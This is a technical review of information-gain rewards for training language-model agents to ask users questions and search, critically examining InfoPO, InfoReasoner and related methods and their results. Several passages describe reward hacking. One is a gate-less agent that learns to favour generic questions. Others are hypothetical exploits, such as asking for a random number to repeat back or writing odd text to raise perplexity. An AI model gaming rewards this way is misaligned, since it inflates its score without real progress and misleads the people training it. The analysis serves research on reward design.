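Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, or how much one reveals about the other. But the reward in their proof compares the actual reply with an average over the replies the user might have given, while their program uses a placeholder instead of that average. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" and the user always says yes. The reply is certain in advance, so the mutual information is zero. The program still rewards the question if the agent would act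 after "yes" but ask again after the placeholder "No information found." Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average gain stayed between 0.193 and 0.220. The choice of placeholder therefore makes little difference, but all four stand for a missing reply, so the test doesn't address the difference between a placeholder and an average over possible replies.

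The InfoPO paper also claims that an agent can't reliably identify a user's wish without earning a minimum total of this reward. This seems wrong if the agent uses a reply later than its next turn. Suppose a user names one of 100 equally likely destinations. The agent always responds "Anything else?", the user always says no, and the agent then books the right flight. The destination didn't change the agent's next action, and the "no" carried no information, so the total reward is zero by the theorem's definition, but the theorem requires at least $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. In practice, InfoPO can therefore give no credit for a question whose answer matters only later.

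### InfoPO's results

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO on three sets of tasks, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. UserGym has eight small environments, with tasks such as planning a trip or guessing what the user is thinking of. In ColBench, the agent has up to ten rounds to find out what a Python function should do and write it. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles airline, retail and telecom customers for up to 50 turns.

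The table compares it with three methods that train on outcomes without an information reward. The first three columns of scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the averages cover all 13 measures.

| Training | Guessing game | ColBench, tests passed | τ²-Bench, retail | Average, Qwen2.5-7B | Average, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.131 | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| UserRL | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.169 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
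| Search-R1 | 0.416 | 0.457 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.405 |
| RAGEN | 0.416 | 0.449 | 0.175 | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| InfoPO | 0.488 | 0.534 | 0.188 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.465 | 0.466 | 0.156 | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.325 | 0.285 | 0.125 | 0.312 | 0.319 |

InfoPO had the best average with both models. It led clearly on ColBench, but on τ²-Bench it led by only about one percentage point with Qwen2.5-7B. Kong and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

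The last two rows are more revealing. Without the task reward, the Qwen3-4B agent finished slightly below the untrained model, so rewarding it only for replies that changed its behaviour didn't make it more useful. (The other average in that row includes an impossible result, in which the agent passes every test in 34.2% of programming tasks but only 28.5% of tests overall.) With the task reward but no gate, InfoPO was roughly level with the methods that had no information reward, so most of its advantage depends on reducing the bonus when outcomes are informative. Performance was stable when the weight $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell sharply at 2.

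### A test with vague questions

An agent might exploit this reward by asking "Could you tell me more?", since a long reply could change the agent's next message substantially without providing anything the task needs. To test for this, Kong and colleagues labelled questions after training. They called a question targeted if it asked for at least one item from a predefined set of relevant details, such as an order number or an email address, and generic if it was a broad opener that asked for none of them.

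They then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards. They also paired targeted and generic questions with similar response lengths and averaged the differences in reward, to check whether targeted questions earned higher rewards only because they led to longer responses.

| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
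| Generic questions among the top tenth of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The agent trained with the gate earned more information reward from targeted questions than from generic ones. The agent trained without it earned slightly more from generic questions, and its conversations grew longer. The gate changes only the weight of each turn's information reward in training, not the reward itself, so the difference comes from what the two agents learned to do. The agent trained without the gate looks like a mild case of bonus hacking in a trained language model, whereas many of the earlier examples were hypothetical.

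Kong and colleagues don't report how many questions they labelled, which tasks the questions came from, how uncertain the figures are or how common each type of question was overall. If targeted questions made up 60% of all turns, their 58.8% share of the top tenth would show no concentration there. The average rewards don't depend on how common each type was. Matching for length roughly doubled the difference in reward, from 0.156 to 0.319. This could happen if generic questions tended to lead to longer responses, but the paper doesn't explain the increase.

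The test also covers only one way to exploit the reward. A request for an order number that the agent already has would still count as targeted. An agent could also ask the user for a random six-digit number and repeat it back. If each digit were one token, the reward would be about $\ln 10\approx2.3$ per token, several times the average for a targeted question. Like the robot that shuffles cards, this agent would be rewarded for resolving uncertainty that it had created.

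### Paying for documents that support the right answer

A search agent's trainer often knows the correct answer, so the program can check whether a search made that answer more likely. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, do this with a method called InfoReasoner:

1. The model answers the question 12 times without documents and 12 times with the documents that a search returned.
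2. A second network judges whether each answer implies each of the others. Answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", form one class.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each class, which gives a rough belief about the answer.
4. The information reward is the rise in the log-probability of the correct class $c^*$:

$$r=\ln p(c^*\mid\text{documents})-\ln p(c^*\mid\text{no documents}).$$

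Hu and colleagues contrast this with IGPO, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that rewards a rise in the probability of the answer's exact wording.

A reward based on semantic entropy, the entropy of the belief over classes, wouldn't require the correct answer. But it can reward a search that misleads the model. Suppose the model gives the right answer half the time and one wrong answer the other half. After reading a false document, it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. Its semantic entropy falls by about 0.49 nats, so an entropy bonus rewards the search, while the reward for the correct class is $\ln(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.3.

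The attempt's total reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus 0.6 times the average information reward per search. Averaging stops the agent from raising its total by repeating a good search, but it can also discourage useful searches. If the first search earns an information reward of 0.8 and a second would earn 0.2, the second lowers the bonus from 0.48 to 0.30. The agent should expect a higher total if it skips the second search, unless that search raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 18 percentage points.

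Some searches are useful only together. An agent asked where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed needs one document to identify the band as Buzzcocks and another to find that Buzzcocks began in Bolton. Hu and colleagues found that the gain from both documents together was higher than the sum of their separate gains. But their algorithm scores each search on its own documents, so the first search gets little credit for making the second possible.

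InfoReasoner's Qwen2.5 models were trained on two sets of factual questions and tested on seven. With 3 billion parameters, InfoReasoner answered 34.6% correctly on average, compared with 30.1% for the best alternative of that size, a version of Search-R1. With 7 billion, it reached 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for AutoRefine. On one small set, Bamboogle, however, the smaller model scored 14.4%, while Search-o1 scored 32.0%. On a harder test of long searches, InfoReasoner succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 26.5% for Search-R1. The information reward made training take about 1.9 times as long.

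Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the information reward in the smaller model:

| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

Every positive weight gave higher accuracy than a weight of zero, which is decent evidence that the reward helps. But accuracy rises and falls irregularly as the weight increases, so some of the differences are probably noise. The headline gain of 4.7 points comes from the best of five positive weights on the same seven test sets, and the average gain across all five is about 2.3 points.

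### When a search makes the model worse

Even an exact Bayesian can become less certain after a contrary report, but a language model can also lose confidence in the right answer because it trusts a text too much. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, the question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, which they are. The search returned pages about a Crowded House song called "Instinct", animal behaviour and *Popular Mechanics*. The agent concluded that *Instinct* was a song and answered no. The information reward was −0.915, which means the probability of the right answer had fallen to about 40% of its earlier value.

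Hu and colleagues describe a negative reward as an increase in the model's uncertainty, but their reward doesn't measure uncertainty. A model that becomes more certain of a wrong answer also gets a negative reward.

They welcome the negative reward because it teaches the agent to avoid searches that confuse it. But it also makes searching riskier than guessing. With a weight of 0.6, the agent in this case loses about 0.55 in total reward, but would have lost nothing if it had given the same wrong answer without searching. If misleading pages are common, the agent may learn to search less. That could improve its answers while it still reads so uncritically, but it would also give the agent less practice in judging what it reads.

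The same reward can give credit for a good search even when the agent later makes a mistake. In another case, the agent looked up who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard* and found a page that mentioned Samuel L. Jackson, but still answered wrongly. The search received an information reward of 0.808, while a reward for the final answer alone would have been zero.

### Perplexity and disagreement

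Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for being unsure about its own work. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, where the agent has nobody to ask and nothing to search. Their first bonus is the average surprisal of the model's own answer $y_1,\dots,y_L$ to a problem $q$:

$$B=-\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\ln\pi(y_k\mid q,y_{<k}).$$

This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Their second bonus is for training methods that include a critic, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. They trained up to 16 critics, each on a different sample of the data, and set the bonus equal to the standard deviation of the critics' predictions.

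Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 48.2% to 50.6% with the perplexity bonus, and from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 critics. The perplexity bonus didn't improve the average when its weight was constant. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

Neither bonus measures information from outside the model. An agent can raise its perplexity by writing something odd, without learning anything. Under ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the perplexity bonus, it stayed less confident when it was wrong, because confident mistakes received the smallest bonus. This side effect could help an agent decide when to ask for help, but Dai and colleagues didn't test whether it makes a model more likely to ask.

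### Safeguards

To stop the model from writing strange but useless answers, Dai and colleagues cap the bonus relative to the task reward $r$:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\Big),$$

where $\omega$ is the weight that falls during training, $\alpha$ rescales the bonus and $\kappa$ sets the cap. With $\omega=1$ and $\kappa=4$, an answer with a reward of −1 can recover at most 0.25, however surprising it is. The cap also means that the bonus is zero whenever the task reward is zero. A lottery result that the agent can't use would therefore earn it nothing, so this safeguard gives up the first condition for a guarantee in order to protect the second.

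Bonuses based on visit counts need different safeguards. Dai and colleagues tried sorting similar answers into cells and counting the answers in each, but most fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, instead estimate counts with a second copy of the language model. Each time a partial answer appears, the program assigns it a new random list of 1s and −1s, and the second model learns to predict the list. Its best prediction for a partial answer that has appeared $n$ times is the average of $n$ random lists, whose squared entries average $1/n$. Predictions for familiar text are therefore near zero, and the bonus is small.

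The program adds up these estimates over the answer and takes the square root of the total. If each of 100 tokens contributes 1, the bonus is 10, whereas taking square roots first would give 100 and favour long answers much more. Before awarding the bonus, Zhang and colleagues filter the tokens that count towards it in three steps. They keep only the tokens with the highest values, such as the top half, then keep only those that appear several in a row, and finally remove irrelevant material, such as code in a mathematics task where it cannot be run.

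The theory behind this bonus assumes that the state each token leads to is always known in advance. That is true when the model writes a proof alone, but not when it asks a user a question, because the reply is unknown. The method therefore encourages varied reasoning but offers little basis for rewarding observation.

A search agent can also earn most of an information-gain reward by taking a shortcut. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 without documents, 0.6 after it pastes the question into a search engine, and 0.8 after a more careful search. The careful search raises the log probability of the right answer by $\ln 4$, or 1.39, but the shortcut already raises it by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. A designer could reward only the careful search's margin over the shortcut, which is $\ln(0.8/0.6)$, or 0.29. The agent would then have a reason to search well, but it would earn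 no bonus when a simple search supplied everything it needed.

A designer could also replace the bonus with a small penalty each time the agent repeats an observation. The agent can't hack this by making more observations, since the most it can get is zero. But an agent that never looks also gets zero, so the penalty can make searching more efficient without giving the agent any reason to start searching.

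### Whether the agents became more willing to look

Information rewards improved task scores, but they didn't consistently lead to more questions or searches. The agents seem to have learned which observations were worth making. In UserGym and ColBench, InfoPO's agents took more turns and wrote shorter messages early in training, and the reward gradually became concentrated in the first few turns. In τ²-Bench, both the number of turns and the length of messages fell from the start, apparently because the untrained model's conversations were already long and repetitive. InfoReasoner answered 41.4% of one set of multi-step questions correctly with a limit of two searches, while Search-R1 answered 34.6% with a limit of six.

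Some of this carried over to new tasks. Kong and colleagues trained on five UserGym environments and also tested on three others, where InfoPO scored higher than the three methods without an information reward. On the unfamiliar search task, Qwen3-4B scored 0.849 with InfoPO, compared with 0.714 for the best of those methods. But the new environments had the same format as the training ones and called for asking or searching. InfoPO also did well in a puzzle game and a simulated online shop, but the model was trained afresh for these, so the results are evidence about the method and not about whether an agent's habits carry over to new tasks.

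None of these experiments offered an agent free information with no bearing on its score and counted how often the agent accepted it. InfoPO gives such information a positive reward only if it changes the next action, and InfoReasoner only if it supports an answer that the trainer already knows. Both rewards stop when training ends. Whether the agent then seeks information depends on its learned habits, and nobody has shown that those habits extend to information it was never rewarded for seeking.
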